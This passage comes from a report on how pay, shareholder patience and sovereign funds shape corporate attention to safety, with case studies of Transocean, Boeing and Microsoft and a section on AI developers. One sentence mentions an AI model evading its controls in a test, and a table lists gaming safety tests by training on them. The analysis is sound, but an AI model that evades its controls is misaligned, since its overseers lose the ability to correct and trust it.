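A real manager would probably not move all 20 hours, since she has a conscience and could be on the rig if it explodes. The bonus would also do less damage if the same work prevented both kinds of accident. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his research moved from narrow models of pay for performance to a broader view, in which companies also use tools other than money to direct people's work. The company could, for instance, make a second manager, who has no injury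 bonus, responsible for preventing blowouts.

### Transocean in the year of Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 Transocean's drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees. A year later the company told shareholders that, by certain statistical measures, 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our company's history". It soon apologised, but Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, called the apology empty.

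The American stock market regulator asked how Transocean had reached this conclusion, and Transocean (2011) explained its calculation in a letter. Safety made up 25% of the executives' target bonus, split equally between two rates. One counted injuries and illnesses that needed more than minor first aid, so a death counted the same as a cut that needed stitches. The other gave each incident points for how serious it could have been, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death. A death counted as much as ten incidents that needed only medical treatment.

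In 2010 the first rate narrowly missed its target and the second beat it. The formula produced a safety payout of 115% of target.

If Transocean's staff worked 40 million hours that year and each of the nine deaths counted separately, the deaths alone would have reduced the total bonus by about 6% of target. For Steven Newman, the chief executive, whose target bonus was $900,000, that is roughly $50,000.

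The board's pay committee accepted Newman's recommendation to award nothing for the injury rate. This cut the safety payout to 67.4% of target, which Gilbert and Tracy (2011) reported as "two-thirds" in *"2010 Safest Year In Company History" Says Transocean*. The parts of the bonus for financial results and building new rigs paid nothing that year. Executives still got 44.8% of their target bonuses, with about 17 percentage points for safety and the rest for introducing new business software.

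The committee had been harsher in earlier years. It cancelled the safety payout in 2008 because of deaths, and the entire bonus in 2009 after deaths in four regions within a short time. Executives lost more in 2009 than in the year of the company's most famous disaster. A board needs some discretion to correct a formula that gives an absurd result, but executives can't respond to a penalty they can't predict.

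Injury rates are a poor guide to disasters because the two often have different causes. Workers get hurt when they slip or someone drops a tool, and gloves and handrails help. A well can blow out because of bad cement or a misread pressure test. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel led by James Baker, a former American secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its refineries were under control.

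### Boeing's changes after the door-plug failure

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight. Boeing then raised the weight of operational measures in its commercial aircraft unit's bonus from 25% to 60% and limited those measures to safety and quality. *How Boeing's Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes* (The Advisors' Blog, 2024) quotes the details from Boeing's proxy statement, which describes executive pay to shareholders before they vote. Fortune (2024) reports that the change also applied to the unit's ordinary staff.

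The new measures included repairing faulty work, finishing fewer jobs out of sequence and reducing injuries. They also included delivering 737 MAX aircraft built before 2023, which brings in cash as well as clearing a backlog.

Boeing also added a condition to its executives' long-term shares. Executives would lose a quarter of the payout from the performance-based part if the company completed two safety goals a year late, and the whole payout from that part if the delay was longer. One goal was to design and carry out a survey of safety culture, and the other was to set limits that determine when an aircraft needs a risk assessment before it moves along the production line. Boeing could complete both on time without making its aircraft any safer, though the second at least changes how the factory works.

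Boeing's *2025 Investor Update* (2025) gives the commercial unit a score of 0% for 2024. Senior executives received 14% of their target bonuses on average, and David Calhoun, the former chief executive, got no bonus. But Boeing also had a long strike and poor finances that year, so these figures don't show how much the safety measures contributed to the fall in pay.

The 60% weight lasted one year. For 2025 Boeing gave more than 100,000 employees a single company-wide score, based 80% on financial results and 20% on safety, quality and the progress of its programmes, as Reuters (2025) reported. Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) shows how the score reached 131% of target:

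| Part of the score | Points if on target | Points awarded for 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free cash flow | 40 | 76 |
| Core earnings per share | 20 | 0 |
| Revenue | 20 | 40 |
| Safety and execution | 20 | 15 |

If the board had awarded nothing for safety and execution, the score would still have been 116%. Outsiders also can't tell how many of the 15 points were for safety, because Boeing's 2026 proxy statement says the committee set no fixed weights within the safety and execution part. The committee could have used a separate multiplier to reduce an executive's bonus to zero, but it set the multiplier at 100% for every senior executive.

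Boeing reports that it cut repairs of faulty work by 30% on two aircraft programmes. The bonus may have helped, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had also capped production of the 737 MAX. The FAA agreed to raise the cap in late 2025 after Boeing kept safety and quality indicators within agreed limits. Permission to build more aircraft was probably a much stronger incentive than a small change in bonuses.

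### Microsoft and security

Microsoft said in 2024 that it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress in security, after hackers had repeatedly broken into its systems. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, asked for a smaller cash bonus that year because of the attacks. His total pay still rose more than 60%, to over $79 million, according to Fortune (2024), because most of it came from shares.

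Security became a measure for executive pay in the following financial year, according to a press account, *Satya Nadella's wage reaches US$96 million as Microsoft shares rise*. The board rated the operational part of Nadella's bonus at about 152% of target, and his cash bonus rose from $5.2 million to $9.56 million. Fintool, a financial data service, puts the weight of the operational part at 30%. If that is right, this part produced about $3.4 million, less than 4% of his total pay, and security was only one element of it.

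### Do such targets change what companies do?

Most research covers pay tied to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals in general, which include safety. Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor found that large American companies became more valuable, focused more on the long term and reduced their emissions after adopting social and environmental criteria in executive pay. Shira Cohen and three co-authors found that companies in many countries improved their ESG results, but not their financial results, after adopting such pay.

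Companies choose whether to adopt these targets, and a company that has just decided to cut its emissions may well add a target for doing so. The improvements are also in things companies can measure every year, and neither study shows whether such pay prevents rare disasters.

Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett found that executives at large American companies hardly ever miss all their ESG targets, but miss all their financial targets far more often. Boards probably set easier ESG targets, though executives may instead try harder to meet them. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argue more broadly that the targets cover only a small part of what matters to employees, customers and communities, so executives may neglect the rest, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. Companies also disclose so little that outsiders often can't check whether an executive earned the bonus.

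Supporters reply that even an imperfect target draws attention to people whom managers would otherwise overlook. A target that counts for little of the bonus is unlikely to distort anyone's work much, or to improve it much. Flammer and her colleagues argue that these people matter to the company's finances in the long run, which is truer of customers and staff than of people who have no dealings with the company.

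### What companies reward in AI

Few companies mention AI in executive pay, and those that do mostly reward using more of it. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans*, written for the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer, reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements from 2026 and found 58 companies with AI in their executive incentives. Only about seven of them (12%) had an explicit AI measure. Pearl Meyer's August 2026 update, *What AI Incentives Reveal About a Company's Strategy*, raised the total to 65 companies, with about nine explicit measures.

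Neither review counts how many of these goals concern safety. Haggerty sorts the goals into adoption, efficiency and business results. The closest to safety are governance goals, such as writing guidelines for employees' use of AI and managing the risks. These are sensible for an insurer or a bank, but they have little to do with whether a new model is dangerous.

*AI as a Performance Metric*, by Batish and Gordon, describes some of the goals. Juniper Networks tied 10% of its annual bonus to winning "the AI opportunity", and the chip company Qorvo tied 20% of a long-term award to using AI tools. Ralph Lauren planned to replace its citizenship and sustainability measures with AI ones. Haggerty found an industrial company that had made a similar swap, so AI goals are sometimes replacing social goals in executive pay.

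No frontier developer appears to disclose tying its executives' pay to a measure of model safety. Anthropic's executives mostly receive options and shares that vest with time, and Musk's award at SpaceX depends on the Mars colony. OpenAI is private and doesn't publish its executives' terms. At Meta, Zuckerberg has long taken a $1 salary and no bonus, as have Page and Brin at Alphabet, so they have no bonus to tie to safety. Microsoft's security measure comes closest, but security against hackers is only one part of making AI safe.

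### Measures an AI developer could use

To reward safety, an AI developer's board could tie executives' bonuses to incident counts, an auditor's findings, tests of the company's models, or whether the company had kept its promises, but executives could game all of these measures.

| Measure | How to score well without becoming safer | Partial remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few incidents | Look for fewer of them, or classify them as minor | Let outsiders count, and reward prompt reports |
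| Few audit findings | Hire a lenient auditor, or narrow what it may examine | Let independent trustees or a regulator appoint the auditor |
| Safety tests passed | Train the model on the tests, or drop the hard ones | Let outsiders write new tests and keep them secret |
| Commitments kept | Promise very little, or rewrite the promise before the deadline | Fix the commitments before the award and publish any change |

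Incidents are the weakest basis for a bonus when the main worry is a catastrophe. Suppose rushing doubles a developer's yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%. An executive with a $1 million bonus that depends on avoiding a disaster would still have a 98% chance of collecting it, so the extra risk lowers her expected bonus by only $10,000. Counting smaller incidents gives the board more data, but it leads to Transocean's problem unless the small incidents have the same causes as the large ones. A model that evades its controls in a test is probably a better warning of a catastrophe than one that gives offensive answers.

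Tests measure the danger more directly, but a model can do well on a test for reasons that don't carry over to real use. Commitments are easier to verify. A board could require, for example, that outsiders finish testing each model before release, and that the company fix any serious fault they find. Executives would lose long-term shares if the company broke either requirement, and revenue growth could not offset the loss. This is narrower than rewarding "safety", but would be harder to manipulate than a score the board decides at the end of the year.

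Such a rule would matter more to hired executives, and to the managers who decide when a model is ready, than to founders who already own shares worth billions of dollars.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Some people worried about AI risk want to remove a financial incentive against raising safety concerns, rather than add a bonus for safety. Developers pay much of their staff partly in shares, including the people who test models for dangerous abilities and advise on whether to release them. An evaluator with $5 million of shares loses $500,000 if she raises an alarm that delays a model and so lowers the share price by 10%. If the company paid her the same total in cash, the alarm would cost her nothing directly.

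Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports paying safety evaluators a flat salary rather than paying them more when they approve a release, because it is hard to measure whether their judgement of an unprecedented risk was honest and careful. A bonus for each fault they found would create the opposite bias, towards exaggeration.

Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares would also be cheap for a large developer. If 200 evaluators each received $600,000 a year in shares, the switch would cost $120 million a year, about 0.1% of the cash Anthropic held in mid-2026. Anthropic already pays its trustees only in cash, for similar reasons.

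One objection to paying evaluators differently from other staff is that colleagues may take a warning more seriously if the person giving it stands to lose money. Evaluators might also seem like outsiders whom other staff can ignore. Neither would matter in a well-run company, because managers would have agreed in advance what to do if a test went badly. Real companies may not be so disciplined, but it still seems unwise to make people lose money for raising an alarm in the hope that others will respect it more.

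The company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. A researcher who builds models one year and tests them the next might refuse the move if it meant giving up shares that could triple in value. A new salary wouldn't remove the conflict of interest for staff who already own shares unless they sold them. Executives, most of whom would still own shares, can overrule or dismiss an evaluator.

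## Long-term shareholders and sovereign wealth funds

Executives can overrule a safety evaluator, but at most companies shareholders elect the directors who appoint the executives. Executives may start planning decades ahead if those shareholders intend to keep their shares that long.

Patient shareholders could encourage managers to plan for the long term in two ways. They may keep their shares through bad news, so that a decision with early costs and later benefits doesn't make the share price fall sharply. They may also monitor managers by learning how the company works and pressing for changes when something goes wrong. Monitoring takes time and money, so an investor who plans to sell next month has little reason to do it.

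### How researchers measure patience

Researchers can't observe how long an investor plans to keep a share, so they infer it from past trading. Large American institutions must report their shareholdings every quarter. From these reports, researchers can calculate an institution's portfolio turnover, the fraction of its holdings that it has sold over some period. Derrien, Kecskés and Thesmar (2013), in *Investor Horizons and Corporate Policies*, sort investors in this way. An early draft with the same title, *Investor Horizons and Corporate Policies* (2009), gives the calculation. For each share that an investor held three years ago, it takes

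weight in the portfolio three years ago × fraction of the holding sold since

and adds up the results. Suppose a fund had 60% of its money in an oil company and 40% in a bank. Since then it has sold half its oil shares and none of its bank shares. Its turnover is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0, or 30%. The draft counts an investor as long-term if its turnover is 35% or less, which is true of about a quarter of them.

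Investors mostly keep their trading habits. In the five years after they were grouped by patience, the most patient quarter sold about 40% of their holdings and the least patient quarter about 80%. But the long-term group includes investors with little in common except that they seldom sell, such as Warren Buffett, who chooses companies carefully, and Vanguard, whose index funds buy whatever is in the index.

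Other measures have different weaknesses.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share turnover | How much of a company's stock changes hands | High-frequency traders can push it up while most owners never sell |
| Holding time | How long an investor has owned a particular share | A patient investor who bought last month looks impatient |
| Portfolio turnover | How much of its earlier holdings an investor has sold | The investor may treat one company differently from the rest |
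| Investor type | Turnover together with the size and spread of an investor's stakes | Two investors of the same type may want different things |

Brian Bushee, a professor at the Wharton School, devised the best-known set of investor types, which he summarises in *Identifying and Attracting the “Right” Investors* (2017). Transient institutions trade often and own small stakes. Dedicated institutions keep large stakes in a few companies. Quasi-indexers own small stakes in many companies and rarely trade.

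None of these measures is very informative about AI developers yet. OpenAI is private, so stakes in it don't appear in the quarterly reports, and the three-year calculation can't include Anthropic's shares until late 2029. The reports also leave out most shares that founders own personally, although founders have most of the votes.

### Holding on through bad news

When a company's earnings fall, its managers can often make up the difference by spending less on research. *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior* (Bushee, 1999) found that managers are less likely to do this when institutions own many of the company's shares, but more likely to when a large proportion of the shares belongs to transient institutions.

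In a later paper, *Do Institutional Investors Prefer Near-Term Earnings Over Long-Run Value?*, Bushee found that where transient institutions own more of a company, more of its value comes from earnings expected soon. Either these investors undervalue distant profits, or they prefer companies with few distant profits.

*Short-Term Investors, Long-Term Investments, and Firm Value* (Cremers, Pareek and Sautner, 2019) studied companies that had just joined the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies. Joining an index brings in new shareholders for reasons that have little to do with a company's plans. Compared with companies that gained few transient shareholders, those that gained many cut long-term investment and reported higher earnings in the short term. Their share prices rose for a while and then fell back, as one would expect if investors had mistaken the cuts for better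 management.

This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, but the new members that attracted transient investors weren't selected at random. Some of those investors may have spotted companies that were about to cut spending anyway.

The work by Derrien and colleagues offers a reason why shareholders' patience should matter even if they never speak to the managers. Suppose a company can spend $90 million on a project that is really worth $100 million. Its shares are temporarily too cheap, so the market values the project at only $80 million. A shareholder who will stay until the project pays off wants the company to go ahead. One who will sell next month would rather have the $90 million as a dividend. If managers give every shareholder's interest equal weight, they value the project at

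V × (1 − xδ),

where V is its true value, x is the proportion of short-term shareholders and δ is the fraction by which the market undervalues it. Here δ is 20%. If 30% of the shareholders are short-term, the managers value the project at $94 million and build it. If 70% are, they value it at $86 million and pay out the money instead.

The 2009 draft tests this on 10,126 American companies between 1985 and 2007. Its main sign of undervaluation is a share price that is low compared with the assets in a company's accounts. When undervaluation by this measure rose by one standard deviation, a company with average long-term ownership cut capital spending by 1.8% of assets, while a company with long-term ownership one standard deviation above average cut it by about 1.6%. The difference for research spending was more than twice as large, at about 0.5% of assets. The company with more long-term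 shareholders also cut dividends and share buybacks by 0.6% of assets, compared with 0.2% for the average company, so it kept more cash to invest.

A low share price may simply mean that a company has poor prospects. The draft therefore repeats the test for periods when the whole market had fallen and for shares that later did unusually well or badly, with similar but weaker results.

Patient investors might also choose sturdy companies that would have kept investing anyway. The draft therefore looks separately at long-term investors whose portfolios resemble the whole market, since they do little choosing, and the results hold for them too. The results are also generally stronger for investors with less than 5% of a company, who do little monitoring, than for those with more. So patience itself seems to be what matters, at least when shares are cheap.

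In theory, whether patient shareholders make an AI developer more careful depends on how the market values its projects. Suppose a data centre costs $110 million and is worth $100 million, but the market values it at $130 million. Short-term shareholders would want the company to build it so that they could sell their shares at the high price, while long-term shareholders would refuse. If the market instead undervalues AI, patient shareholders will fund more data centres. Anyone who hopes that patient capital will slow AI development is therefore assuming that the market overvalues AI. The published evidence concerns undervalued companies, so the predictions about overvalued ones are mostly theoretical.

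Patience also helps only with temporary losses. If a developer delays a model for extra tests and its share price falls as a result, a patient shareholder can wait for a recovery, but there is no reason to expect one if the tests prevent harm only to outsiders.

### Monitoring the managers

Managers may avoid risky innovation because they are lazy or because they fear that failure will cost them their jobs. Large shareholders could push a lazy manager to work harder. They could also reassure a frightened one, because an owner who knows the business can tell bad luck from bad management.

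Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013), in *Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, tried to find out which explanation is right. They followed 803 large American companies from 1991 to 1999 and measured innovation by counting patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. A company with 10 percentage points more institutional ownership had about 7% more patents by this measure, after adjusting for its patents before the study began and its research spending.

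Aghion and colleagues found that the link between institutional ownership and patents was strong in competitive industries and close to zero elsewhere. The pattern should be reversed if shareholders mattered because they kept managers from being lazy, since strong competition already forces managers to work hard. In a smaller sample of 249 companies, chief executives were also less likely to lose their jobs after a fall in profits if institutions owned more of the shares. Both findings suggest that institutions protect managers who take risks.

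Institutions might have bought shares in companies that they already expected to innovate. Aghion and colleagues checked this using membership of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Membership raised institutional ownership by about nine percentage points, and the index's owner says it doesn't choose members for their investment potential. When the researchers used only the differences in ownership that came from membership, the estimated effect of ownership on patents was larger than before. However, joining an index attracts institutions of all kinds, so the result is evidence about institutions in general and very weak evidence about patient ones.

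The results for Bushee's types are awkward for supporters of patient capital. A company with 10 percentage points more ownership by dedicated institutions had about 13% more patents, and one with 10 points more ownership by transient institutions had about 17% more. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant. Ownership by quasi-indexers, who are also patient, had almost no effect. Aghion and colleagues suggest that a shareholder needs either enough influence over managers or a credible threat to sell. Dedicated institutions have the influence and transient ones can credibly threaten to sell, but quasi-indexers can do neither.

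A theory by Edmans explains how frequent trading might help companies invest for the long term. Investors who can sell easily have a reason to research a company, and their trading brings what they learn into the share price. A manager with a good long-term project then has less reason to fear that the market will overlook it. Giannetti and Yu (2020), in *Adapting to Radical Change*, likewise argue that short-horizon investors can benefit companies facing an upheaval, as AI companies surely are. But Fang and others found that when shares become easier to trade, more transient investors arrive and innovation falls, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Transient Institutional Investors Really Impede Innovation?* (2023).

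So it isn't settled whether fast traders harm innovation in general. They seem most likely to do so when a company is close to falling short on earnings, the situation Bushee studied.

More innovation does not necessarily make AI safer. A shareholder who protects a chief executive after a bad year might be protecting one who delayed a dangerous model, or one who spent too much on building it. At Anthropic, ordinary shareholders have little say over whether the chief executive keeps his job, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors.

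*Do long-term investors improve corporate decision making?* (Harford, Kecskés and Mansi, 2018) provides the most favourable evidence on monitoring. It found that companies with more long-term investors manipulated their earnings less, committed less fraud, and produced more and better innovations. They also became more profitable than the stock market had expected. According to *The Virtue of Patience*, a summary from the Foster School of Business at Harford's university, the study covers 1985 to 2012 and also found fewer defaults and bankruptcies.

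Fraud and bankruptcy are closer to catastrophe than patents are. An owner who presses managers for honest accounts may also learn about other problems, and a company that avoids bankruptcy must have avoided some large mistakes. But shareholders lose money from both fraud and bankruptcy, so they would want to prevent them even if they cared about no one else.

Harford and colleagues also found that long-term investors discourage many kinds of investment and encourage payouts. Derrien and colleagues found that patient owners lead to more investment and lower payouts when shares are cheap. Patient owners may well restrain wasteful spending in ordinary times and protect useful spending in bad ones. The finding by Harford and colleagues is probably more relevant to an AI developer with a high share price, and it gives some support to the idea that patient owners would restrain a building boom.

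Jesse Fried, a critic of short-term executive pay, doubts that long-term shareholders want managers to maximise the total value a company creates, because these shareholders can also profit at the expense of those who sell. Suppose a company has $40 of cash and other assets worth $60, and its ten shares trade at $8 but are worth $10. It could spend the cash on a project worth $45, which would make each share worth $10.50. Or it could buy back five shares at $8 each, leaving assets worth $60 for the other five, or $12 a share. Shareholders who keep their shares would prefer the buyback, although it forgoes the project's $5 gain.

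Patient owners don't usually seem to do this. Derrien and colleagues found that undervalued companies with more long-term owners paid out less. Still, the example shows why a high return for long-term shareholders doesn't prove a company has been well run for anyone else.

### Sovereign wealth funds

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund owned by a government. Many of these funds exist to turn a temporary windfall, usually from oil, into lasting wealth. *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) gives the example of Kiribati, a group of Pacific islands whose main export for decades was guano, bird droppings used as fertiliser. Its leaders set up a fund in 1956 and taxed the foreign companies that mined the guano. The last guano left the islands in 1979, but the fund grew to about $600 million, ten times the country's yearly output. It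 still provided 30% of the government's revenue when the article appeared.

A sovereign wealth fund looks like the ideal patient investor. A bank has to repay its depositors, and a mutual fund has to sell shares when its customers want their money back, but a sovereign fund usually faces no such demands and needs little ready cash. It can also buy a stake large enough to make monitoring the company worthwhile.

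But governments have other aims, and politicians face elections or rivals long before a fifty-year investment pays off. Bernstein and colleagues examined 2,662 investments by 29 sovereign wealth funds, comparing funds with and without politicians involved in their management, and funds with and without outside managers.

| | Politicians involved | Outside managers involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that an investment was in the fund's own country | 41 percentage points higher | 27 points lower |
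| Price of companies in the chosen industry, as a multiple of yearly earnings | About 4 higher | About 5 lower |
| Change in that multiple over the next year | 4.2% lower | 2.3% higher |

Sovereign wealth funds with politicians involved tended to buy into industries that were already expensive and then became cheaper, which Bernstein and colleagues call trend-chasing. For investments in listed companies, returns over the following six months were 16% lower when politicians had a role.

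The researchers' findings that these funds prefer to invest at home and get poor results there fit the idea that politicians use the money to prop up local companies. But the researchers say they can't establish causation. A government with a struggling economy may be more likely both to put ministers on the board and to invest at home. Outside managers look good in this comparison, though hiring them can shorten a fund's horizon in other ways.

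This finding is a reason to doubt that sovereign funds will bring calm judgement to AI. A fund with a mandate to provide for future generations can still invest rashly if a minister wants to join the latest boom. The politically run funds in the study tended to buy highly priced investments, and AI companies have commanded very high prices in 2026.

### What happens to companies that sovereign funds buy into

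*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) compares 1,018 purchases of shares in listed companies by sovereign funds between 1980 and 2012 with 5,975 purchases by private financial investors. After allowing for movements in the wider market, the company's share price rose by an average of 4.82% when a private investor announced a purchase, but by only 0.84% when a sovereign fund did.

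Most of this gap arises because sovereign funds tend to choose larger, more profitable companies and buy smaller stakes, not because governments own the funds. After Bortolotti and colleagues adjusted for these differences, a gap of 1.31 percentage points remained. They estimated its cost at more than $60 million for the average investment.

A sovereign fund might differ from a private investor in three ways. It might monitor managers better because it is more patient, which would make the share price rise more when it invests. It might instead pursue political aims, or stay passive to avoid giving offence, and either would make the price rise less. Prices rose less after sovereign funds invested than after private investors did, which counts against better monitoring. The gap was larger when a fund took a board seat, and when a fund under close government control bought a bigger stake. A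 passive fund would do neither, so politics seems to be the better explanation.

The gap was smaller for funds more independent of their governments, most notably Norway's. *Taming Leviathan*, by Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss, found that the gap was larger for funds from undemocratic countries and for investments at home.

Share prices reflect only what investors expect at the time, but the companies' later results followed the same pattern. Over the three years after a sovereign fund invested, their profitability and sales growth fell compared with companies that had attracted private investors. Again, the fall was larger where a politically controlled fund had bought a large stake. Bortolotti and colleagues also cite research by Knill, Lee and Mauck, who found that shares became less volatile and returned less in the five years after a sovereign fund invested. The companies may have become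 more cautious, but complacency could produce the same result.

This is fairly good evidence that patience alone doesn't make a government a good owner for other shareholders, but weaker evidence about whether it would be a good owner for everyone else. If investors expected a sovereign fund to persuade a chemical company to stop polluting a river, and expected this to reduce profits, they would value the company's shares less, which would appear in the study as a discount.

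### Governments as owners of AI developers

In principle, a government has better reasons than any private investor to prevent an AI catastrophe. It would lose tax revenue and have to pay for the damage, and its citizens would be among the victims. The $1 trillion company described earlier could spend $10 billion to cut the probability of a $20 trillion disaster from 0.5% to 0.1%. If a government owns 1% of this company and its country would suffer 1% of the harm, or $200 billion, the government's share of the cost is $100 million. The measure lowers the country's expected loss by $800 million in year ten, which is worth about $600 million today at a 3% discount rate and about $200 million at 15%. So even an impatient government should want the company to pay for the measure.

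But the benefit goes to the country, while the cost appears in the fund's accounts. If the government judges its fund managers by their returns, they will weigh a loss of $100 million against a gain of perhaps $30 million from the fund's own shares, and vote against the measure. Ministers would have to tell them to count the harm to citizens. That is political interference, which the independence of funds like Norway's is supposed to prevent, and the studies link it to worse results. A fund can hardly stay independent enough to invest well while carrying out its government's safety policy, unless the government writes that policy into the fund's mandate in advance.

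Governments may also want things from an AI developer that have nothing to do with safety. A sovereign wealth fund might ask for data centres in its own country, early access to new models, or help with surveillance. Even a government that is worried about a catastrophe could want the company to move faster to avoid falling behind a rival state.

These aims matter most when the government is accountable to no one. Several of the largest sovereign funds belong to monarchies on the Persian Gulf. In 2012, Abu Dhabi's main fund held $627 billion and a Saudi fund held $533 billion, according to the list in Bernstein and colleagues. AI developers need money on that scale to pay for computing.

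One argument for accepting such money is that refusing it achieves little. If a careful developer turns down $10 billion, the fund can offer it to a less careful rival, which will use it to get ahead. A small stake also needn't bring any power. If a fund owned 5% of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would have about 2.5% of the vote on general matters. If it held Class N shares, it would normally have no vote, but would still get a share of the profits and a few reports.

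Opponents can reply that every developer can say the same about its rivals, so the argument would lead all of them to take the money. They can also object to enriching an authoritarian government, whether or not it gains any influence. A successful AI company could make its early investors enormously richer, and that government would decide how to spend its gains.

A shareholder without votes can still have influence if the company expects to need more of its money. Suppose a developer raises $50 billion every year and one fund provides $10 billion of it. Even if the fund makes no threats, managers will know which public statements, or which refusals to sell to a particular ministry, might make next year's $10 billion harder to get. This is the more serious objection, because limits on voting and board seats don't address it. A developer could reduce the danger by capping the proportion of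 new money it takes from any one government, though a cap is easiest to keep when the company isn't short of cash.

A developer's dependence on a fund's money would also let the fund insist on precautions. The fund could promise $10 billion in five yearly instalments and pay each one only after outside evaluators had finished testing the developer's latest model. Losing a $2 billion instalment would be harder for the developer to ignore than a shareholder vote. The fund would need to agree the tests with the developer before paying anything, because after the last instalment it would have only an ordinary shareholder's influence.

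Competition between investors limits what a fund can demand. If a fund asks for safety tests that would cost the developer $500 million a year in delayed revenue, the developer will prefer an investor who makes no such demand, unless the fund pays more for its shares or offers some other concession worth about as much. A government might accept those terms if it counted the harm to its own citizens that the tests could prevent, but a fund that cared only about its return would not, however many decades it meant to hold the shares.

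## How fund managers shorten the horizons of pension funds and endowments

A pension fund ought to be nearly as patient as a sovereign wealth fund. If a teacher starts saving at 25, her fund may still be paying her at 90, so it can wait decades for a return. But pension funds and endowments mostly hire outside firms to choose their investments, and they often dismiss a firm after a few poor years. This gives the firms little reason to consider returns that are decades away.

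### From the saver to the company

Several parties help invest the teacher's money in companies. Trustees run the fund, a consultant advises them on whom to hire, and an asset manager buys the shares. The table uses an imaginary pension fund to show how people might judge each of them.

| Who | Who judges them | What counts | Over what period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trustees | Savers and the employer | Whether the fund can pay its pensions | 40 years in principle, but they report every year |
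| Consultant | Trustees | Results of the managers it recommended | Three to five years |
| Asset manager | Trustees and consultant | Returns compared with a market index | Every quarter, with a decision after three years |
| Company executives | Asset managers and other shareholders | Earnings and the share price | Every quarter |

The three-year decision is realistic. Larry Swedroe, who writes about investment research, gives three years as the typical review cycle for institutional managers.

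*Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023) describes how American funds choose a manager. The trustees ask for proposals, usually with a consultant's help, and narrow the applicants to two to five finalists, who present in person. Past returns and personal ties both matter a great deal. Managers with connections to the fund's officials were about 18% more likely to be hired, but earned no better returns afterwards.

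Trustees don't seem to follow their own forecasts. In *Institutional Investor Expectations, Manager Performance, and Fund Flows*, Howard Jones and Jose Vicente Martinez found that institutional investors rely on past returns and consultants' recommendations rather than on how well they expect a manager to do. They explain that these investors make the choice that is easiest to defend. If a manager does badly, a trustee who hired him after a good year can point to his record, while one who hired him after a bad year has only her own judgement to point to.

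### Why managers avoid investments that pay late

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the standard account of how this affects managers. The paper is about specialists who bet that mispriced assets will return to their correct price, but its argument applies to anyone who puts other people's money into investments that take a long time to pay off.

Suppose a manager invests a $100 million fund in shares that cost $80 and are really worth $100. A year later the price has dropped to $72. The shares are now a better investment, because the gain still to come has risen from 25% to 39%. But her clients can't see what the shares are worth. They see a 10% loss, which could mean bad luck or a bad manager, and some of them leave. In the simplest version of Shleifer and Vishny's model,

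new size of fund = old size × (1 + a × return),

where a measures how strongly clients react. If a is 1, nobody leaves and the fund shrinks to $90 million. If a is 3, it shrinks to $70 million, because clients withdraw another $20 million. The manager has to sell shares at $72 just when she would like to buy more. If she expects this, she will buy fewer of them in the first place.

The clients are reacting reasonably to losses. When some managers are much better than others and nobody can observe skill directly, a loss is evidence against a manager. If the clients already knew a manager was good, the same loss would be a reason to give her more money.

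Suppose a fund manager owns no AI shares because she thinks they are overpriced. They start at 20% of the index and rise 30% a year for three years, while everything else rises 5% a year. She ends the third year about 21 percentage points behind the index. If AI shares then fell by 80% and the rest stayed flat, she would be about 14 points ahead, but her clients might have dismissed her by then. Something similar happened in the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s. *Why Are Most Funds Open-End?* (Stein, 2005) cites evidence that hedge funds were reluctant to bet against the bubble, and that investors as a whole reduced such bets as prices soared.

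Clients could solve this by agreeing not to withdraw their money, but they seldom do. At the end of 2002, open-end funds, which let investors withdraw on demand, held 96% of the assets in American mutual funds, excluding money market funds. Closed-end funds, which don't, held the other 4%.

Stein explains how competition can produce this result even when the result makes everyone worse off. If all funds were closed-end, a good manager could win clients by letting them withdraw their money whenever they liked. A bad manager wouldn't make that offer, since her clients would soon discover she was bad and leave. But once good managers offer easy withdrawal, any manager who doesn't offer it looks bad, so they all have to.

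In his numerical examples, only a quarter of managers turn out to have good ideas, and the rest slowly lose money. If a client gives one of the others $100, it shrinks to $95 by the time he can withdraw, and to $60 if he stays to the end. A manager with good ideas can choose a smooth investment that turns $100 into $146 over about five years, or a slow one that turns it into $300 but has a 10% chance of showing a loss part-way through. To keep her clients, she must look better than the bad managers even if that happens, so she puts only part of the money into the slow investment.

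| Can clients withdraw? | Possible early loss on the slow investment | Share of money in it | Clients' average result from $100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Any size | 100% | $120 |
| Yes | Everything | 5% | $110 |
| Yes | 10% | 50% | $127 |

When the early loss could be total, good managers become so cautious that their clients would do better if they couldn't withdraw their money. When the loss could be only 10%, clients do better with the right to withdraw, because leaving bad managers saves them more than the good managers' caution costs them. Even then, the right to withdraw halves the money that goes into the slow investment.

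### What happens when pension funds switch managers

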